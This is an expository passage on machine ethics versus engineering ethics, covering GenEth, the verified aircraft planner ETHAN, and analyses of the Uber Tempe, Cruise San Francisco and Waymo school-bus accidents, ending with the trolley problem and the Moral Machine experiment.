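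Winfield, Blum and Liu deliberately did not add a rule for choosing between H and H2, because they thought such a rule needed ethical rather than engineering grounds. That is a good reason for engineers not to decide that one person matters more than another, but the robot could have chosen without ranking the two. If it had picked one at random and kept to that choice, it would probably have rescued somebody in most of the 14 runs, and both would have had an equal chance. Leaving out the rule was also an ethical decision, because it affected what the robot did in a tie, and the robot often let both fall.

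The conditions were also much easier than those on a road. A motion-tracking system supplied the positions of all the robots, the experimenters gave A the location of the hole, and the simulator ran on an external laptop. A's software assumed that H would continue in a straight line at the same speed, whereas a pedestrian may stop or run back. Vanderelst and Winfield later applied the approach to humanoid robots in *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016). In four experiments, their robot protected another robot, which again stood in for a human.

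### GenEth, which learns from ethicists

GenEth is a program that works bottom-up, taking an ethicist's judgements about particular cases and finding a general principle that fits them (Anderson and Anderson, 2014). In one example, a car can take control from its driver, and the ethicist judges whether it should do so when the driver is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something.

The ethicist first identifies what is morally relevant. For driving, there were five features: preventing a collision, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. Each action gets a whole number for each feature, positive if it serves that feature and negative if it goes against it. In one case, the driver keeps drifting out of the lane with nothing ahead. In the order above, the scores are

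taking control: (1, 1, −1, 0, 0)
leaving the driver alone: (1, −1, 1, 0, 0).

The ethicist judges that the car should take control. GenEth subtracts the worse action's values from the better action's and stores the difference, (0, 2, −2, 0, 0). Here a gain of 2 in staying in lane justifies a loss of 2 in the driver's autonomy. In another case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object. The ethicist judges that the car should not interfere, and the difference is (0, 0, 2, 0, 0).

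GenEth begins with a principle so loose that it counts every action as at least as good as every other. It then tightens the principle until it accepts all the ethicist's judgements and rejects their opposites. After these two cases, one action is preferable to another if

lane ≥ 1, or (lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1),

where "lane" and "autonomy" stand for how much better the action does on those features. The car can override the driver if this keeps it in lane better. Otherwise, overriding the driver costs too much autonomy.

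After six cases, the principle has five alternative clauses. An engineer can trace each clause back to the judgements behind it, which nobody can do with the weights of a neural network. But six cases leave large gaps, because one clause still accepts any action that improves lane keeping, whatever else the action does. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to miss a child, and taking control would steer the car back into the lane and into the child. Taking control satisfies the clause about lane keeping, and leaving the driver alone satisfies the clause about preventing harm, so the principle treats the two actions as equally good. Another case would correct this, and Anderson and Anderson expect more cases to refine the principle. Still, someone has to think of the missing case, just as safety engineers have to search for unlisted hazards.

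To test GenEth, Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists 28 questions about driving, search and rescue, reminding patients to take medicine, and responding to patients who refuse treatment. The ethicists' answers matched the program's in 123 of 140 responses, or 88%. Each ethicist agreed with the program on between 75% and 100% of the questions, and a majority agreed with it on every question.

The result is less impressive than it looks because about 60% of the questions came from the cases GenEth had learned from, and the ethicist with 100% agreement worked on the project. Without that person, agreement falls to 95 of 112 responses (85%), which is still high and suggests that ethicists agree on many ordinary cases. But agreement about 28 short descriptions, with the relevant facts already picked out, is weak evidence about how a car would behave in traffic.

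Anderson and Anderson argue that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. Tolmeijer and colleagues reply that not acting is also a decision with moral consequences. Each position makes sense in some settings. A hospital robot that reaches a disputed case can wait for a nurse, but a car travelling at 72 kilometres an hour, four seconds from a pedestrian, cannot wait for a human to decide, and it will continue at that speed if its software does nothing.

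### An aircraft that ranks its emergency plans

Winfield and colleagues report that the philosophers Arnold and Scheutz object to testing a machine by its answers alone, because the answers do not reveal the reasoning behind them. Arnold and Scheutz recommend verification instead. *Formal verification* uses mathematics to establish that a system meets a stated requirement. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues applied it to a program that makes ethical choices, and tried it on a simulated unmanned aircraft.

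*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes how the program, ETHAN, works. In normal flight, it uses ordinary plans, on the assumption that engineers have already checked them. In an emergency that those plans do not cover, planning software proposes new ones. Each new plan has labels for any collision it might cause and any of the Rules of the Air it would break. ETHAN compares the labels with an ethical policy, which ranks principles by how bad it is to break them, and selects the plan whose violations are least bad under that ranking.

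Suppose the engine fails and the planner finds three places to land: a field with walkers in it, a car park full of unoccupied cars, and an airfield that the aircraft can reach only by flying against the traffic pattern. If the policy ranks injuring people as worst, damaging property next and breaking a rule of the air as least bad, ETHAN selects the airfield. If the airfield is out of reach, it selects the car park.

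The policy ranks its principles but gives no probabilities, so whoever builds the labelling software must decide how probable an injury has to be before a plan counts as injuring people. If any probability counts, almost every landing will break the top principle, but if only near-certainty counts, the aircraft may put the walkers at serious risk to spare some cars. Planning software for cars can instead assign a numerical weight to each person's risk, which raises further moral questions.

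To verify ETHAN, the team used *model checking*, in which a program works through every possible run of a model of the system and checks whether a property holds in all of them. An ordinary test covers only the cases someone thought to try. Dennis and Fisher give the simple example of a robot that chooses between two or three tasks according to Asimov's laws. For any pair of tasks, the first law may favour one, the other or neither. Three tasks make three pairs, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations to check for that law alone. Model checking showed that the robot chose a task that endangered itself, breaking the third law, only when every other task broke the first or second law.

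Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, had already applied this approach to the software of the robot that predicts before it acts. The team proved a similar property for the aircraft: if ETHAN selects a plan that breaks a principle, every other available plan is worse according to the policy. Such proofs can be slow. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) cites a report that verifying four properties of the aircraft took four days.

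### What the proof leaves open

The team proved that ETHAN chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". In this kind of software, a belief is a stored statement about the world, and Charisi and colleagues note that ETHAN relies on other components to determine which principles a plan would break. If the camera misses the walkers and the labelling software marks the field as empty, ETHAN may land on them. The proof would still be valid, because the program followed its policy on the information it had. ETHAN also cannot choose the best landing site if the planner fails to propose it.

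The proof also does not establish that the policy is right. If someone ranked property above people, a model checker could prove with equal certainty that the aircraft follows that ranking. Dennis and Fisher argue that having the people affected approve the rules is not enough to solve this problem, and they give the example of a smart home program that failed to evacuate people from a fire.

The program used the principle of double effect, a moral theory from Catholic theology. The principle permits an action with both good and bad effects only if the bad effect is not a means to the good one. In one scenario, a house was on fire at night, and the program could turn on the lights and attempt an evacuation. Its designers gave people's safety a value of 10 and gave having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. The total was 9, so weighing the good effects against the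 bad favoured evacuation. But people needed the lights on to see their way out, so the program classed the lights as a bad means to a good end and ruled out the evacuation.

Each statement in that program looks reasonable, and many people would have approved the list without noticing the problem. Even the designers had not fully understood the theory's conditions. They could not at first agree on a fix, though Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the electricity use as a later consequence of the lights being on, so that it is no longer a means to the evacuation.

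They conclude that developers should check both whether the program follows its moral theory correctly, as with ETHAN, and whether it does the right thing in specific situations where the right thing is clear. For example, the house should always evacuate people in a fire, by day or by night. The second check can expose a bad rule even without a complete theory of ethics, but it does not help with dilemmas on which people disagree.

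Verification before use is also less reliable for a machine that keeps learning. Costantini (2020), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, proposes that such machines check themselves at run time as well. The designer writes conditions that must hold over certain periods, and the software checks them at set intervals. If a condition fails, the software takes a countermeasure, such as replacing one of its own components. This method still requires the designer to know which conditions to write.

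### Formal and robotic work in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has concentrated on writing moral requirements precisely enough for software to check them. One example is the SLEEC rules described earlier, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements. Radu Calinescu of the University of York presented the SLEEC framework at a tutorial on Formal Ethical Agents and Robots in Manchester on 2 November 2026. According to *Don't fear, the machine ethicists are here* (Scallan, 2026), the framework turns people's expectations of an autonomous system into precise rules that developers can check. For the burning house, a rule might require both the lights and the evacuation whenever there is a fire at night. Developers would not have to derive that requirement from a theory of double effect, and residents could understand what they were approving.

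The economist Marcus Pivato spoke at the same tutorial about what to do when nobody knows which moral theory is correct. One proposal treats the theories as voters. In a Borda count, each theory ranks the available actions, and an action gets a point for every action ranked below it. Scallan wondered whether combining theories this way might bring us closer to moral truth, but reports that Pivato was not sympathetic to the idea.

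Using a Borda count in a machine also has a practical problem. An aircraft's choice of where to crash should not depend on how many bad options its planner lists, but under a Borda count it can. Suppose two theories rank emergency plan A above plan B, and a third ranks B above A. A wins by 2 points to 1. The planner then adds two poor plans, C and D. The first two theories rank the plans A, B, C, D, and the third ranks them B, C, D, A. A now gets 3 + 3 + 0 = 6 points and B gets 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, so B wins, although every theory still ranks A and B in the same order as before.

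Pivato left open how an agent should decide when it may be unaware of some possible outcomes. Safety engineers face the same open-world problem, and moral theorists do not yet seem to have a better answer than engineers do.

The field remains small. Louise Dennis, who chaired the workshop's programme, recalled that only about five people attended the first one, and described it as a lively community now. In a talk published in July 2025, Winfield (2025) was still using the e-puck and humanoid trials to illustrate an ethical robot. None of this work is evidence that a car or aircraft in public service would make better moral choices with an explicit rule than without one. Language models, which companies train in values on a much larger scale, are a different case.

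### What machine ethics demands of developers

A machine can apply a moral rule only if it can recognise the facts to which the rule applies. The care robot, for example, had to tell frail people from fit ones. In the e-puck trials, the experimenters supplied the location of the hole, and in GenEth's test, people had already described each situation in words. A car has to extract this kind of information from cameras and radar within a fraction of a second, even in rain.

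The rule should be explicit enough for someone else to read. Winfield and colleagues want a panel of users, ethicists, lawyers and civil society representatives to examine the rules of any explicitly ethical machine, or the training cases if the machine learns its rules. They also propose a probationary period in which people review every ethical decision the machine makes, and a secure log of those decisions. Such a log would have been useful even in the e-puck experiment, where the researchers had to study videos to find out why robot A had rescued nobody.

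Developers must also justify the rule. ETHAN's software could, in theory, report which principle each rejected plan would have broken, but the people who ranked the principles would have to justify the ranking. Moor adds that a machine can be competent to make a decision and still be the wrong one to make it. A robot might plan excellent meals for someone who would rather choose their own dinner. So the makers of a car that can override its driver must justify both how it decides when to intervene and why the car should make that decision.

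Finally, developers have to protect the rule against tampering, because a machine that can work out how to protect people has most of what it needs to harm them. Robot A selects the action with the lowest danger score for the human. If someone changed "lowest" to "highest", the robot would use the same predictions to steer people towards holes. Developers therefore need to control who can alter the rule and detect any change before the machine acts on it. An attacker could also disable SMIRK's brakes, but would find it harder to make SMIRK target pedestrians, because its software does not compare how different actions would affect them.

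## Telling the two apart in real accidents

After an accident, people usually have several complaints at once: the car should have detected the person it hit, it should have braked, the company cut corners, and the company hid what happened. Some of these belong to engineering ethics and others to machine ethics. Four questions help sort them.

1. Whose conduct are we judging?
2. When did someone settle the decisive choice?
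3. Given what the machine perceived, would a better moral rule have changed the outcome?
4. What would repair the fault?

These questions help analyse an accident but do not settle legal liability. They work best on one complaint at a time, because a single accident can involve a careless test programme, a badly ranked pair of rules and a misleading press briefing.

If a company ignored a warning, we are judging people, so the problem belongs to engineering ethics. A car that steers towards a cyclist to avoid a pothole raises a problem of machine ethics, because the complaint is first about how the car selects its actions, even though someone built it to select them that way. The timing of the decisive choice also helps distinguish the two. A manager may have made it months before the accident, the software may have computed it in the last second, or a press officer may have made it the next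 morning, when nothing in the car could affect it.

To find out whether a better moral rule would have helped, we keep everything the software had registered the same, as with the cyclist at the roundabout, and change only the rule. We rely mainly on this question because people settle almost everything about a machine in advance, so asking who made a decision and when nearly always leads back to people.

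Asking how engineers would fix the problem is a way to check the other answers. If they would fix it by collecting more pictures of people at dusk, calling it a flaw in the car's ethics is misleading.

### Four combinations

Sound engineering and a sound decision rule need not go together, so there are four combinations.

| | Sound decision rule | Poor decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound engineering** | A child runs out from behind a van. The car detects the child at once and brakes fully, but has no room to stop. | The hospital robot never confuses two drugs, but gives the last dose to whoever asked first. |
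| **Poor engineering** | The car has a rule to slow down near people on foot, but nobody tested its detector at dusk. | Nobody tested the detector at dusk, and the car keeps its speed whenever its software cannot identify what is ahead. |

Someone is hurt, or may be hurt, in all four combinations, so the harm alone does not show which one an accident belongs to. Real accidents are also harder to place than invented ones. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo taxi struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Education Week (2026) quotes Waymo's claim that, according to its own model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, and that its car hit the child at a much lower speed. If so, the accident might belong with the child behind the van. But even if the car braked well, it could still have been going too fast for a street full of children. NHTSA,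 the federal agency that regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation, partly into how Waymo intended its cars to behave near schools when children are arriving and leaving.

The cases below, from Tempe, San Francisco and Austin, were chosen because their unusually full public records make them good for trying out the questions. Three cases chosen this way cannot show how common each kind of failure is.

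### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo belonging to Uber's self-driving unit hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and the street lights were on. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the seconds before the crash in detail.

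The car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h), almost exactly the speed of our imaginary car on the country road. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was over 100 metres away. Gentle braking, at about a quarter of the maximum Uber allowed its software, would have stopped the car in that distance, but the software never determined that the car needed to stop.

| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it predicted she would go |
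|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately nowhere and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
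| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path partly from its past positions, but it discarded that history whenever the object's classification changed. It treated unknown objects as stationary and generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along it. Herzberg was walking across the lanes. According to the NTSB, the software never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and the design did not account for people who do that.

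For most of this time, a better rule about pedestrians would have changed nothing, because even the strictest rule would not apply if the software registered a bicycle travelling along the next lane. Long before that evening, engineers had decided how the software would classify objects and predict their paths. After the crash, Uber's engineers changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes. Uber said the revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019).

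Uber's failure to provide for people outside crosswalks seems more likely to have been an oversight than a moral judgement that jaywalkers deserve less protection, but a competent hazard analysis should have caught it. The central reservation had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath and four signs telling people not to cross there. Cities tend to put up such signs where people do cross, and Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

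The last 1.2 seconds are different, because by then the software had registered a bicycle in the car's path. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which the car could avoid a collision only by braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing its braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for a way around it. The safety driver could take over during that second, but the software gave no alert that it had begun. If the permitted braking could still prevent a collision after the delay, the car would apply it. If not, the software would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, without braking hard just to make the collision less severe. Uber said it added the delay because false alarms could have made the car brake or swerve violently.

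A better rule could have mattered here. When the delay began, the car was going 43 mph (19.3 m/s) and had about 22 metres to go. With immediate braking at 7 m/s², its speed at impact would have been

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 m/s,

or about 18 mph, which is much less likely to kill a pedestrian than the actual 39 mph. This calculation assumes that the brakes reach that strength instantly. Under Uber's limit on how fast braking could build up, the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph, so removing the delay alone would not have helped much. Uber would have had to relax that limit as well.

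By setting the delay and the limits, Uber traded the danger of a false alarm against the danger of a real collision, much as the SMIRK team did when it chose a network. This is a moral choice about what the car should do, so the rule can be criticized as machine ethics. But it was also a design decision by Uber, which relied on an alert human in the driver's seat. Delaying the brakes for a second might be defensible with two attentive employees in the car, but this car had only one, and phone records show that employee was streaming a television show.

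The answer is also mixed because "what the machine perceived" can include the machine's own uncertainty. The software had registered that its classification of an object ahead kept changing. With a rule to slow down for anything it could not identify, the car would have responded to that information several seconds earlier, using the same sensors. How a car should act when its software is uncertain is a problem for both fields, and the missing rule was both a lack of caution in the moral sense and a missing safety requirement.

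Other complaints about Tempe are easier to classify. Volvo had fitted the car with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies explained that the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Still, the NTSB found that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the rest. An emergency braking system of the kind already on sale might well have saved her without any new moral rule.

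The NTSB identified the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had been looking down towards her phone for about a third of the time the car was moving, and had looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. If she had been attentive, she would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. But people who supervise a machine that nearly always works tend to stop paying attention, a problem the NTSB calls automation complacency. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber had recently rewarded her for her overall performance. Uber had a camera pointing at its safety drivers but rarely checked whether they were following the rules. Fortune reports that Uber had also cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash.

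Fortune adds that the unit had no standalone safety division and no formal safety plan. The NTSB traced the poor risk assessment and supervision to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of the testing as a factor, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

By law, the NTSB does not assign blame, so its "probable cause" is not a judgment of who behaved worst. The safety driver was the last person who could have prevented the death, but she had a few seconds, while Uber's managers had months in which they could have kept the second safety driver, watched the camera footage or asked how their software would respond to someone crossing the road.

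### The Cruise taxi in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, and the taxi hit her too. Its software classified this second impact as a side-on collision. As CarExpert explains, the car therefore pulled over when it should have made an emergency stop. It dragged the woman underneath it for about 20 feet.

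Pulling over after a minor collision is a sensible rule, because it clears the road and gives passengers a safer place to get out. The car followed this rule as its designers intended, but it had wrongly classified the collision as side-on. This suggests an engineering failure that could be fixed with better sensing of what the car has hit and where.

Yet the design also let a heavy vehicle move off based on a single classification. If Cruise had required its cars to stay put after any impact until a sensor or a person had confirmed that nobody was underneath, the taxi would not have moved, even with the wrong classification. Under such a rule, cars would sometimes block a street for several minutes after hitting a traffic cone, and an ambulance might be waiting behind. Cruise could have weighed these delays against the chance of dragging someone, which would have been a moral judgement about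 the car's behaviour. As in Tempe, the answer is mixed because a more cautious rule could have made up for poor perception.

The actions of Cruise's staff the next day are a separate matter and much easier to classify. Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review them. By Cruise's account, the firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and examined more than 200,000 documents. It found that in meetings with regulators and other officials on 3 October, Cruise had played, or tried to play, a 45-second video of the whole event. According to The Verge, poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly in three of those meetings. More than 100 Cruise employees already knew that the car had dragged the woman, but nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging in the meetings.

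Cruise also showed the media an incomplete video. Fortune (2024) reports that the law firm Quinn Emanuel attributed this to the company's fixation on shifting blame to the human driver. The firm criticised Cruise's "passive, nontransparent approach" to its regulators but found that the evidence did not establish an intent to deceive them in the oral briefings. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) gives a reason to read this finding with some care, pointing out that the firm's clients include both Cruise and General Motors and that its report contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions.

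The authorities took a harder view. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless licence on 24 October 2023, according to Luu's summary of the report. In December, the state's Public Utilities Commission ordered Cruise to explain why it had left information out of its original accident report. The commission said Cruise had withheld information about the dragging and had provided no video, according to InsideEVs. By January 2024, the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had also opened investigations, Smart Cities Dive reported. In November 2024, the Justice Department announced that Cruise had admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and would pay a $500,000 fine. The admission concerned a written report, so it does not contradict the law firm's finding about the oral briefings, but it makes Cruise's silence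 in those meetings look worse.

No rule programmed into the car could have changed this, because people made the decisive choices after the accident. The remedy is for a company to tell its regulators the most important fact plainly. Under the engineers' codes, leaving out a material fact is a failure of honesty whether or not anyone meant to deceive. It is also a safety failure, because officials who do not know that a taxi dragged someone cannot properly judge whether other taxis with the same software should stay on the road. Cruise kept its licence for three weeks after the accident.

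### Waymo taxis and school buses

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop sign on a folding arm. In Texas, drivers must stop when a bus shows these signals, because children may be about to cross the road. In September 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis began driving past school buses while the signals were on.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after a media report about a Waymo taxi. The taxi had come out of a side street, passed in front of a stopped bus near the children getting off, and turned left around the bus. Waymo's taxis were covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought it very likely that there had been other such incidents.

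On 10 December, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. It explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that the manufacturer fills in. Waymo had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. In August 2025 it released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a taxi that was stopping or had stopped for a school bus sometimes computed that it might be obstructing the bus, or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way.

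This is the clearest example of a bad decision rule among the three cases. The taxi had detected the bus and was already yielding to it. It was supposed to both stay stopped for the children and keep out of the way, and it wrongly gave priority to keeping out of the way. A ranking like the one in ETHAN, the emergency software for aircraft, would have kept the taxi still if it placed children's safety above a bus's progress. Waymo fixed the software so that moving out of the way no longer takes priority over staying stopped for the bus.

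This was also an engineering failure. Earlier versions of the software had the feature for priority vehicles and did not behave this way. The feature became dangerous when Waymo changed another part of the software, and the checks before release did not catch the effect. A reviewer who read only the rules might have approved them, because the fault appeared when the old rules operated on new predictions. The people who tested the update therefore contributed as much to the failure as whoever set the priorities.

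The response Waymo describes was fairly good. The first event it knows of happened on 22 September, and its own monitoring found it. Engineers identified the cause in October, and the company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

The incidents continued, and on 20 November a lawyer for the Austin school district wrote to Waymo about 19 of them. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) mentions one in which a taxi stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. According to Carrier Management (2025), five of the incidents happened in November, after Waymo said it had updated its software. Those five are weaker evidence than they seem, because Waymo was still installing the update until 17 November and some of the taxis may not have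 had it yet. An incident on 1 December, recorded in the AI Incident Database, is harder to explain that way.

Another incident, on the morning of 12 January 2026, had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo taxi in Austin that stopped for a school bus before any other vehicle did. Its software sent a question to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", although the bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out. The taxi then drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles with human drivers.

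Correcting the priority between two rules would not have prevented this incident, because the taxi had stopped and then acted on a wrong answer from the remote assistant. On the bus's camera, though, it might look just like the incidents of the previous autumn. Waymo could have made its cars wait until the bus drove off, whatever the assistant said, but there is little point in a car requesting help if it ignores the answer. The more obvious complaint concerns the operator, and depends on what the assistant could see, how much time there was to answer, and who had checked that assistants could recognise a school bus's signals. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent the previous month, NHTSA had already asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around school buses. The NTSB's findings on the January incident are preliminary, and it has not yet determined the probable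 cause.

In November 2026 NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened another, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had fixed the problem. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that most of the incidents took place after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished its update. According to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026), Waymo replied that it had made important improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a taxi can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation.

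### The decision to keep driving

The Austin district also asked Waymo to keep its taxis off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3:00 to 7:00 in the afternoon while the company worked on the problem, School Transportation News reports. Four days later, NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo declined to suspend service during those hours. The district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, said the company disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk (WSMV, *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say*, 2025).

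Here we are judging managers, who made their choice in November and December 2025, while the cars were in service. A better decision rule in the cars would have made that choice unnecessary, but the managers had to decide what to do with the cars they had. Their choice is a question of engineering ethics, even if a bad decision rule caused every incident.

In Waymo's defense, nobody had been hurt, and the company contended that its updates had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*. If that was true, a pause might have sent passengers to human drivers who pass stopped buses more often. Checking the claim would require knowing how many times Waymo's taxis had encountered a stopped school bus, and NHTSA asked the company for that number in December 2025. Waymo also worked on the fault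 with the district, bringing two cars to tests with seven of the district's buses. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, later said that Waymo and the district were collecting data on different lighting patterns. The Verge noted that Waymo did not commit to staying away from school buses in the meantime.

However, a good average safety record is a weak defence when a company knows about a specific defect. The district's request concerned a particular danger to children, at predictable times, from a fault that Waymo had not yet shown it could fix. Under ALARP, Waymo would have had to show that the cost of the pause was grossly disproportionate to the danger it would have removed. It might have been able to do so, since the pause would have lasted eight hours a day and covered both rush hours. But Waymo did not answer when Reuters asked why it had refused to halt operations around the schools.

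Waymo has restricted its service for other faults. In 2026 it recalled software that could let a car enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. According to NHTSA's notice, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it developed the fix. After another recall, over cars that could drive into standing water, it tightened its limits on operating in bad weather, according to a separate NHTSA notice. Giving up freeways may cost Waymo less than giving up the busiest hours in a whole city, but it could have chosen a narrower restriction, such as keeping its taxis off school bus routes at those times. After the incident of 1 December, which happened two weeks after every car had the update, Waymo had little reason to be confident in its fix, and continuing without any such restriction is hard to defend.

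## Why the two are confused

None of the accidents in Tempe, San Francisco and Austin involved a car choosing which of two people to kill. Yet much of the public discussion of driverless cars has been about that choice. Roff (2018) complained in *The folly of trolleys* that scholars and pundits tend to focus on the trolley problem and overlook design choices that are morally more important. Someone who learns about the subject this way will naturally assume that the ethics of a driverless car is about what its software does in the last second before a crash. Ambiguous labels and ordinary ways of talking about machines add to the confusion.

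### How a thought experiment became the public picture

In the philosopher Philippa Foot's original case, the brakes of a trolley (a tram) fail. The driver can stay on the track and kill five workmen, or steer onto another track and kill one. Most people think the driver may steer, but most think a surgeon must not kill one patient for organs that would save five others. For philosophers, the trolley problem is to explain why these judgements differ. In discussions of driverless cars, "the trolley problem" usually means only a *dilemma case*, in which every available action harms someone, so the system must in effect choose whom to harm.

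The Moral Machine, an online game launched in June 2016, presented millions of people with dilemmas about a driverless car that was about to crash (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, *The Moral Machine experiment*, 2018). Players saw two possible outcomes, one if the car stayed on course and one if it swerved. Each outcome killed one group of up to five characters and spared another. For example, the car might kill three elderly people crossing against the signal, or its own three passengers, one of them a boy. Players clicked on the outcome they preferred in each case.

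Each session had 13 cases. One was entirely random, and the other twelve tested six factors twice each: species, number of characters, age, gender, fitness and social status. The software also varied whether the car had to swerve to spare a group, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The game collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* puts the number of players at about 2.3 million.

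For each factor, Awad and colleagues calculated how much more likely players were to spare one kind of character than the other. For age, the difference was 0.49. Since sparing one group meant killing the other, players must have spared the younger group roughly three times in four (0.745 − 0.255 = 0.49). The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Players had weaker preferences for sparing women over men and people of higher status over those of lower status.

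The preference for the young was weaker in a group of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a largely Latin American group. Players from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

The meaning of these preferences is less clear. The players were volunteers, not a representative sample, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers against treating the results as decisive. The game also gave players no way to say that a person's age or status should not matter. Bigman and Gray ran studies with a revised format in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020) and concluded that the forced choice had produced the apparent preference for unequal treatment. A player who always had to kill either an executive or a homeless person might save the executive slightly more often without wanting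 cars to check anyone's status.

### The Mercedes dispute

In October 2016, while the game was still collecting answers, Mercedes-Benz seemed to give its own. *Car and Driver* quoted Christoph von Hugo, a safety manager at the company, as saying that if a car could be sure of saving only one person, it should "save the one in the car". *Mercedes-Benz's Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders* (Morris, 2016), a report in *Fortune*, presented this as a decision to value passengers more than bystanders.

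Within days, Daimler, which owned the brand, said that the magazine had misquoted von Hugo and left out some of his words, according to Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians*. Daimler's official position was that neither programmers nor automated systems may weigh the value of human lives, and that choosing one person over another would be illegal in Germany. The company said it had never decided in favour of a car's occupants.

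A misquotation seems unlikely, because Auto Express' *Mercedes autonomous cars will protect occupants before pedestrians* printed nearly the same remark in slightly different words, which suggests it was recorded separately. But both magazines could have left out context. Von Hugo argued that after sacrificing the car to save people outside, nobody could know what would happen to them next, so the car should protect the people who could be saved with certainty. His reasoning did not depend on passengers mattering more. It was partly a claim about what a car can predict and control, which an engineer could test, but much of the press took it as a ranking of human lives.

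Von Hugo also said that "99 percent of our engineering work" went into preventing such situations. The figure is surely not literal, but the priority is sensible. Jalopnik thought he was sidestepping the question, and in a way he was, because reporters had asked about machine ethics and he answered with engineering ethics. Preventing dilemmas is the more important job, but it does not determine what the car should do when prevention fails.

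### What is wrong with the picture

A dilemma case assumes that the car knows what each action will lead to. *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (Nyholm and Smids, 2016) describes a case in which it would not. A heavy truck veers towards a car with five passengers, and the car can escape only by swerving onto the pavement, where an elderly man is walking. The car cannot know how much the truck weighs or whether its driver will brake at the last moment. It can only estimate how slippery the road is, and the man might jump clear. The car therefore can't be certain that staying on course would kill the five passengers or that swerving would kill the man.

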